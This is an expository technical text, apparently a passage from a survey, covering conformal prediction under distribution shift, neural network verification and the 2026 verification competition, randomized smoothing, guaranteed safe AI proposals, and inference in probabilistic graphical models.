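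A developer can validly choose a confidence cutoff using the same kind of bound as for a fresh test set. The developer starts with a high cutoff and uses the held-out cases above it to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, then lowers the cutoff step by step and stops before the limit becomes unacceptable. The limit depends on how many cases are above the cutoff. If there are 300 and the network is right about all of them, its error rate could still be close to 1%. In tests on tissue images by Mehrtens and colleagues, rejecting more images eventually lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few images remained. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

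### Sets of answers from language models

A language model has too many possible answers for a conformal method to score them all, but the method can score a sample of them. For mathematics and science questions, Fayyazi and colleagues sample several answers. In the simplest form of their score, each distinct answer's score is the fraction of samples that gave a more common answer. If ten samples contain "42" six times, "24" three times and "12" once, the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9, and any answer that did not appear scores 1. With a threshold of 0.7, the prediction set contains "42" and "24". For programming tasks, where almost every sample is different, the score is the position of the first program that passes the tests, divided by the number of programs sampled. If the third of eight programs is the first to pass, the score is 3/8.

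Sampling can't provide useful sets when the correct answer never appears among the samples. If this happens for 30% of questions, 90% coverage requires a threshold of 1, which includes every possible answer in the set. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore set the coverage target 5 points below the share of questions that the model can solve within the maximum number of samples. In this example, the target would be 65%.

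Fayyazi and colleagues use these sets to save computation in reinforcement learning. The training program stops sampling answers to a question once the set contains only one answer. This reduced the number of samples by 49% to 70% at about the same accuracy. For a fixed number of samples, the guarantee limits the share of all questions for which the set's only answer is wrong, but it does not limit the error rate among the questions where sampling stops. Training also changes the model, so they have to recalculate the thresholds periodically.

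### Coverage under distribution shift

Exchangeability can fail when the data change after calibration. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured the effect of COVID-19 on eight supply-chain classification tasks. The models were not neural networks but gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020 and used half of the records from February to July to calibrate them for 90% coverage. The table gives their coverage on the other half and on later records, averaged over 50 training runs.

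| What the model predicts | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, items | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, orders | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so a shortage of calibration data can't explain the drops in coverage. When Lee repeated the experiment on data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell far less. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, so their results didn't help predict which models would fail.

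The models for sales group and shipping conditions relied mainly on a document number, and few of the later numbers had appeared in training. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, coverage tended to fall more when a single feature accounted for a larger share of a model's SHAP attributions (a rank correlation of 0.85). This warning sign may not be reliable for neural networks, for which the correlation was only 0.43 and could easily have arisen by chance.

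Deep networks also lose coverage under shift. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on ImageNet and tested it on corrupted photographs. Coverage averaged 78.7% at the mildest of five corruption levels, 58.7% at the middle level and 29.8% at the most severe. The average prediction set grew only from 2.7 classes to 3.3, so users could barely tell from its size that coverage had fallen.

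Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on new images from the same clinics but not on images from two other clinics. It also missed the target on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion with tumors. A hospital can lose the guarantee if a disease becomes more common, even if its scanners and patients are otherwise the same.

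### Restoring coverage

The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate on labeled cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the two new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 such images. But each new site needs its own labels, and the data may change again after that.

#### Weighting and unlabeled data

Weighting gives more influence to the calibration examples that best represent the new data. Suppose 80% of the calibration films are clear and 20% are blurred, but the proportions are reversed in use. Each clear film gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each blurred film a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the blurred fifth of the films would have four-fifths of the total weight. The threshold is then roughly the score that has 90% of the total weight at or below it. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that exact weights restore coverage if the chance of each diagnosis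 for a given film stays the same. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights.

Correia and Louizos learn the weights from unlabeled images in the new setting. The correct answer's score for such an image is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible answers. They use these limits to calculate the largest possible average error in coverage, then choose weights to minimize it. This needs no assumption about the type of shift, but it does not guarantee the target coverage. They compared it with the earlier kind of estimated weights and with entropy scaling, which enlarges the sets when the network's predictions are more uncertain.

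| Method | Coverage, middle level | Set size | Coverage, most severe | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.7% | 3.3 | 29.8% | 3.3 |
| Estimated weights | 71.7% | 12.7 | 48.2% | 29.4 |
| Weights learned from score limits | 89.4% | 72.2 | 74.7% | 151.4 |
| Entropy scaling | 93.7% | 119.3 | 86.1% | 282.0 |
| Best possible, using labels from the new setting | 89.9% | 80.1 | 89.7% | 338.6 |

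At the most severe level, even the best possible correction needed sets with a third of the 1,000 classes to restore coverage, and sets that large are of little use to anyone who has to act on them. Entropy scaling also depends on the mix of classes. When Correia and Louizos changed how common each class was, coverage at the most severe level fell to 31.2% with entropy scaling but stayed at about 75% with the learned weights.

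Another approach uses the network's own answers as labels for the new data. The resulting sets contain at most one answer (unless there are ties), so their coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) therefore substitutes a random answer whenever the network is uncertain, which raises the threshold. The analysis assumes that the mix of classes stays the same and the images change by a limited amount. With a target of 80%, the method raised coverage on the most distorted CIFAR-10 images from 30% to 78%, using sets that averaged 4.8 of the ten classes. On the most distorted handwritten digits, coverage rose only from 24% to 53%.

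#### Online adjustment

Gibbs and Candès introduced a method in 2021 that changes the threshold after every case. It replaces the fixed miss rate a with a working value aₜ and updates it by the rule

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes balance one miss. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. The method needs to receive the correct answer soon after each prediction, and it guarantees only the average over time.

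In Lee's study, online adjustment raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 47.5 to 71.8 percentage points. However, the prediction sets for sales group grew to 74% to 89% of its 459 classes. Lee considered only the shipping conditions model still usable, and its sets contained about 30% of its 45 classes.

#### Auditing

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small set of new labels to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old network's answer will be right. If the network gives a tumor a probability of 0.95, but the audit model gives that answer only a 0.6 chance of being right, the method replaces the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 with 0.6 and 0.4. It then applies split conformal prediction with the remaining labels. A second version sets the thresholds so that coverage holds separately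 for cases that the audit model rates as more and less reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the network's training data and 10% from another. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall because they were all calibrated on the new mixture. Ordinary conformal prediction still fell well short of 90% on images where the network was unreliable, and a network retrained on the new labels produced unnecessarily large sets. The audited sets covered those images better and were about as small as the ordinary ones. The method assumes that future cases resemble the new labeled ones. It also splits those labels between training the audit model and calibrating the sets, so with very few labels the audit model may be too poor to identify the difficult cases.

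## Proofs about every input in a region

A 90% coverage guarantee allows one miss in ten, and the misses can all occur in the same kind of patient. Verification aims to prove mathematically that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, however rare. For a network that diagnoses X-rays, the region might be every image that differs from a given X-ray by at most 1% in each pixel, and the property might be that the diagnosis stays the same.

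A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a property, and looks for an input in the region that violates the property. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Ordinary testing can also find counterexamples, but it can't prove that there are none, because the region contains too many inputs to try.

### Why verification is hard

As in provable repair, the output is a linear function of the input for any fixed pattern of on and off ReLU units. A linear program can therefore quickly find a violating input or show that none exists for that pattern. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

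Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and a solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

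clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

This equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the values of the n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 0.5, the three conditions in each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause outputs 1, so even an impossible puzzle would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to exclude fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that those units let through every value between 0 and 1, and repaired the proof with a different check:

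ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

For x between 0 and 1, this is 0 only at the two ends. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends a standard method for linear programs. Its trial values can temporarily break the ReLU rule, and it corrects them one unit at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if the unit needs repeated correction. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes delaying the split as the key idea. On networks with 300 units, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

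The time a proof takes also depends on the size of the region. For one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input value would not alter the answer. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### Bounds on the output

Most of today's leading verifiers start by calculating limits on what the network can output. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

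for x between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the lowest and highest possible value of each unit through the network. Each of the two units can output anything from 0 to 1, so their sum must lie between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two units can't both be on. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the units as independent.

Splitting the region at x = 0 recovers the true range. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is off, so y = −x, which has the same range. The interval bounds for the whole region would be too loose to prove a property such as y ≤ 1.5, but the bounds for the two halves would prove it.

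Linear bounds can avoid some of this splitting because they keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, then

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

for any slope a between 0 and 1. Adding the upper bounds for the two units gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, the exact maximum of y, because the terms with x cancel. The lower bound depends on the slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, it is y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With a slope of 0.5 for both, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact.

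The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this idea. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the verifier improves by following the gradient of the bound, much as training improves a network's parameters. Most of the computation is multiplying large matrices, so it runs quickly on graphics processors.

### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes sometimes leave a gap between the bounds and the network's true output range. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x exactly. Suppose we want to prove that its output never differs from x by more than 0.1. For x between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds prove only that the difference is at most 0.5. If we split the region at x = 0, each unit is either on or off throughout each half, and the bounds prove that the difference is 0.

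Branch and bound applies such splits systematically:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole region, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise choose a unit that could be either on or off, and create a separate case for each. For networks with few inputs, it is often better to divide the input region.
4. Repeat these steps for each unresolved case. The property holds once every case has a proof.

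For a ReLU network, this procedure must eventually finish, because a case is a linear program once every unit's state is known. But it may take far too long. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) analyzes Reluplex in the same terms and notes that Reluplex apparently has no strategy for choosing which case to examine first.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using the splits without solving a new linear program for each one. Suppose the verifier has the poor lower bound y ≥ x from earlier and is examining the case x ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βx from the right side keeps the bound true in this case. With β = 1 the bound becomes y ≥ 0, so the guaranteed minimum rises from −1 to 0. The verifier adjusts β along with the slopes.

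### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held an annual competition for verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check over a region of inputs, and a time limit. The organizers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

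A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets 0 if it gives no answer. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only when the answer has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organizers rescale the points on each benchmark (a set of related instances) so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

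| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck was a close second to a tool that several universities had developed over many years.

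#### Aircraft networks

The competition's oldest benchmark comes from Katz and colleagues. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". One property to verify is that a network never ranks "clear of conflict" best when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

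In 2017, Reluplex proved the first of ten properties for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances of the benchmark. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since Reluplex did not use graphics processors.

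#### Large networks and unsolved cases

VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network in the table below. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Most of the proofs took 9 to 26 seconds, but the last three took about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

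The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier of small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers of small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
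| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they use softmax and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that a simple method could verify, as they did for the photographs with 100 and 200 classes, so the table doesn't show how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. The 18 proofs also don't establish that VGG-16 is generally robust, since each covers changes to one image.

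Developers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, but the networks become less accurate. One benchmark uses six classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of two networks classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still answer correctly after any change of up to 2/255 in each color value. When changes of up to 8/255 were allowed, networks trained for that limit had an accuracy of about 57% and a proven accuracy of about 35%.

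Some of the gap comes from the verifier's time limit rather than from weakness in the networks. A wider network trained for changes of 2/255 had a proven accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6% for the smaller network. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two.

### Rounding errors and unsound verifiers

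Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, or on one machine if it adds the same numbers in a different order. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small margin. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and the highest output in the region is 0.99995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input that produces that output as a counterexample. A tool that proved the property and a tool that reported a violation could then both be marked correct.

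In 2026, the organizers required every submitted input to lie exactly within the region and recalculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference software also rounds.

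A verifier is unsound if it can report a proof of something false. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe such a fault in Marabou, which placed third that year. A rival team found that, on the vision transformer benchmark, the commercial solver inside Marabou could report that no violating input existed where researchers expected counterexamples.

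Competition scores can fail to reveal this kind of fault because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark contains almost no instances with known counterexamples, so a program that always reported a proof would score very well on it. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, many in about one second, and received full marks. α,β-CROWN left 77 of them unresolved. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the score is weak evidence of that, especially because ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

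Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one, which kept it out of first place on that benchmark. The other uses 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, encoded in networks much like those in the NP-completeness proof. A simple baseline tool received 14 penalties on it. Tools are also penalized for invalid or missing counterexamples, so not every penalty indicates a false proof. For example, a late bug in a tool called Agate corrupted its counterexamples and led to 955 penalties.

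Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check each step. A user would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size and design because it only has to run the network, while verifiers have to analyze its internal computations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier that this procedure defines, not to the original network.

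The noise in each input value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ under this noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the input whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

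The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the answers, which for two answers is a flat boundary with the top answer on one side. If that answer has a probability of 0.9, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving the input that far toward the boundary lowers the probability to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement can make the answer change at a shorter distance.

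In practice, a program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the proof has a small chance of being wrong. Even if the network gives the same answer for every one of 100,000 noisy copies, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p₁ is only 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably unchanged within a given radius. On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images) to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. But a radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it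 changes each by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

### What the proof covers

The main objection to verification is that a proof covers only the property and region that someone specified. An X-ray network might diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's stamp on the image and still be provably robust to a 1% change in every pixel. The proof wouldn't cover erasing the stamp, which changes some pixels by much more than 1%. The proof also doesn't show that the original diagnosis was right, since a network that gave every X-ray the same diagnosis would pass any robustness test of this kind.

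People can also write down the wrong property, and a verifier can't determine whether a counterexample reflects a fault in the network or in the property. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks, but later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are designed to favor repeating the previous instruction. Another counterexample confirmed a real inconsistency that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

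Even a correct property may cover only part of what matters. The aircraft proofs cover the instructions but not whether two aircraft that follow them will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

Some researchers try to define more realistic regions. One competition benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the task is to determine whether a classifier recognizes all of them. Another benchmark takes sentences that users might write to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is human, and generates rewordings of each. A language model turns the rewordings into lists of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of the chatbot benchmark's instances, but the classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. In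 both benchmarks, how realistic the region is also depends on a model that has not been verified.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from networks to their effects on the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

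The guarantee can be a limit on a probability. For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how aircraft move, including the effects of wind and slow reactions by pilots. The specification might require the chance of two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other to be below one in a million per flight. The verifier would have to prove that the whole system, including the network, meets this requirement.

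Critics reply that such a proof is about the world model, which may differ from the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach because models are only approximate and nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. He considers the problem worst for the most important threats, such as harmful new molecules, because their effects on people depend on biology that nobody can model in enough detail.

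To see why this objection matters, suppose the proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If we know nothing more about what happens in that case, the overall limit is about 1%, which is 10,000 times higher, and proving a stricter limit within the model would hardly lower it.

Supporters of the proposal allow for an imperfect world model. The model can include several rival theories and represent uncertainty about them, and a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer system if they disagree. The monitor helps only if the disagreement appears before the harm. That is reasonable to expect for two aircraft on a collision course, whose movements follow well-understood physics and can be tracked every second. It is much less reasonable for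 a drug whose side effects appear after ten years, or for an AI system that influences people's decisions in ways no one has thought to measure.

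## How probabilistic graphical models handle uncertainty

The world models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI must represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. A probabilistic graphical model does this with a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges show direct dependence. Together with some small tables, the graph defines a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values. Peharz (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that an ordinary classifier learns only the probability of a label given its inputs. A joint distribution determines the probability of any of its variables given any others.

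### From a graph to small tables

Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, distinguish two main types of graphical model. In a Bayesian network the edges are arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

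P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow if and only if the patient has pneumonia, the scanner plate is dirty, or both. The two causes are independent, and pneumonia also makes a cough more likely.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is present | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | none | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dirty plate | none | 0.1 | 1 |
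| Shadow | pneumonia, dirty plate | 1 if either is present, otherwise 0 | 4 |
| Cough | pneumonia | 0.8 with pneumonia, 0.2 without | 2 |

The network needs 8 numbers, while a single table of all 16 combinations would need 15, since the probabilities sum to one. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. *Using Deep Neural Network Approximate Bayesian Network* (Jia, Zhou and Li, 2018) describes ALARM, a standard diagnostic network with 37 variables, 46 edges and 509 parameters. A single table for 37 yes-or-no variables would need about 137 billion numbers, and a table for ALARM would be even larger because many of its variables have more than two values.

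The missing edges make this saving possible, and each one is an assumption. In the example, no edge joins the cough and the shadow, so once we know whether the patient has pneumonia, knowing whether they have a cough doesn't change the probability of a shadow.

A Markov random field has edges without arrows. Its tables, called factors, contain nonnegative scores instead of probabilities. To find the probability of a combination of values, the model multiplies the combination's scores and divides the product by the sum of the products for all combinations, called the normalization constant. Suppose three pixels in a row can each be tumor or healthy tissue, and each neighboring pair scores 3 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. The products for the eight combinations add up to 32, so the probability that all three are tumor is 9/32, or 0.28. If the pixels were independent, it would be 0.125.

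### Reasoning from an effect to its causes

The probability of a shadow is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Pneumonia always produces one, so by Bayes' theorem

P(pneumonia | shadow) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53

The probability of a dirty plate is also 0.53. If a technician then confirms that the plate was dirty, the probability of pneumonia falls back to 0.1, because a dirty plate always produces a shadow, with or without pneumonia. If the plate was clean, pneumonia is certain. This pattern is called explaining away. Peharz gives the example of a doctoral student with disappointing results who finds a bug in the code and so has less reason to fear that the theory is wrong.

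The tables explain both the answer and its uncertainty. The diagnosis of pneumonia is uncertain because a dirty plate accounts for the shadow equally well. The tables also show which observation would reduce this uncertainty most. Given the shadow, the entropy of the diagnosis is 1.00 bits. Inspecting the plate would lower it to 0.25 bits on average, while asking about a cough would lower it only to 0.72. However, this explains the model's reasoning, which matches the world only if the edges and tables are accurate.

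Missing observations need no special treatment. If nobody has asked about the cough, we add the probabilities of having a cough and not having one. These are 0.8 and 0.2 for a patient with pneumonia, and 0.2 and 0.8 for one without. The total is 1 either way, so the probability of pneumonia given the shadow stays at 0.53. It rises to 0.82 if the patient has a cough and falls to 0.22 if not. Peharz gives the example of a patient with 20 brain-wave sensors, two of which fail. The same rule yields the exact answer from the other 18.

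The rule assumes that values are missing at random, so the fact that a value is missing adds no information about the diagnosis. If doctors skip the cough question for patients who look well, a missing answer is evidence of health, and the model needs another variable for whether the doctor asked.

### Exact inference

Adding up all combinations is feasible for four variables but not for 37. Variable elimination avoids this by removing one variable at a time. To find the probability of pneumonia given a shadow, it takes these steps:

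1. Keep only the table entries that match the observed shadow. The shadow's table now gives 1 if either cause is present and 0 otherwise.
2. Remove the cough by summing over its two values. The result is 1 with or without pneumonia.
3. Remove the dirty plate by multiplying its table by the shadow's and summing. With pneumonia the result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and without it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
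4. Multiply by the table for pneumonia, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by their total, 0.19, gives 0.53 and 0.47.

For a chain of 20 yes-or-no variables, direct summation has about a million terms, while elimination never handles more than a few numbers at once. The size of the tables depends on the order in which variables are removed. If one disease has 20 symptoms, removing the symptoms first keeps every table small, but removing the disease first creates a table over all 20 symptoms, with about a million entries.

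Belief propagation reuses these partial sums to find the probabilities of all the variables at once. Each part of the graph sends its neighbors a message, a short list of numbers that summarizes the evidence on its side. In the example, the message from the shadow to pneumonia is (1, 0.1), the result of step 3. If the patient has a cough, the message from the cough is (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying both messages by the prior of (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.08 and 0.018, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.08/0.098 = 0.82. When the graph has no loops, one sweep of messages in each direction gives the exact probabilities for every variable.

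In a graph with loops, belief propagation can count the same evidence more than once. The junction tree algorithm prevents this by merging variables into clusters that form a tree, but the table for a cluster grows exponentially with the number of variables in it. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, analyze another method, called conditioning. It fixes the values of a few variables to cut the loops, runs belief propagation for each combination of values, and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each combination. Fixing ten yes-or-no variables would take 1,024 runs, and finding the best set of variables to fix is NP-hard. Some programs run belief propagation on the original graph and accept an approximate answer, though the algorithm may never converge.

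### Sampling

Sampling uses random cases to estimate the result instead of computing the sum. The simplest version draws each variable after its parents and discards every case that doesn't match the observations. In the example, it would discard the 81% of cases without a shadow.

Likelihood weighting instead fixes the observed variables and weights each case by how probable it makes the observations. Suppose the patient has both a shadow and a cough. Of 1,000 cases, about 100 have pneumonia and get a weight of 0.8, while 90 have only a dirty plate and get 0.2. The other 810 have neither cause, so they get a weight of 0 and add nothing to the estimate. The estimate is 80/(80 + 18) = 0.82, which matches the exact answer. The share of wasted samples grows as the observations become rarer. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each set of observations and found that likelihood weighting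 came within 0.1 of the exact probability 99.3% of the time on a network of 8 variables, but only 89.6% of the time on ALARM.

Gibbs sampling starts from one case that fits the observations and repeatedly redraws one unobserved variable at a time, given the current values of the others. It can be slow to move between competing explanations. Given an observed shadow, the sampler can get from pneumonia alone to a dirty plate alone only by passing through a case with both, and each redraw of the plate has a 10% chance of making it dirty. If each cause had a probability of one in a million, the sampler would hardly ever switch between them.

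### Hardness and treewidth

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The 3-SAT puzzles used in proofs about neural networks show why. A Bayesian network can encode a puzzle by giving each of its n variables a 50% chance of being true, adding a variable for each clause, and using a final chain of variables to check that every clause holds. The probability that every clause holds is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it gives the number of solutions as well as whether one exists. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) accordingly describes inference as #P-complete, which places it among the hardest counting problems of this kind.

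Even an estimate guaranteed only to be within a factor of two would solve the puzzle, because it must be zero if the puzzle has no solution and positive if it has one. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996) that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he considered. Sampling from the puzzle's network is easy, but if a puzzle with 50 variables has one solution, only about one sample in 10¹⁵ will find it.

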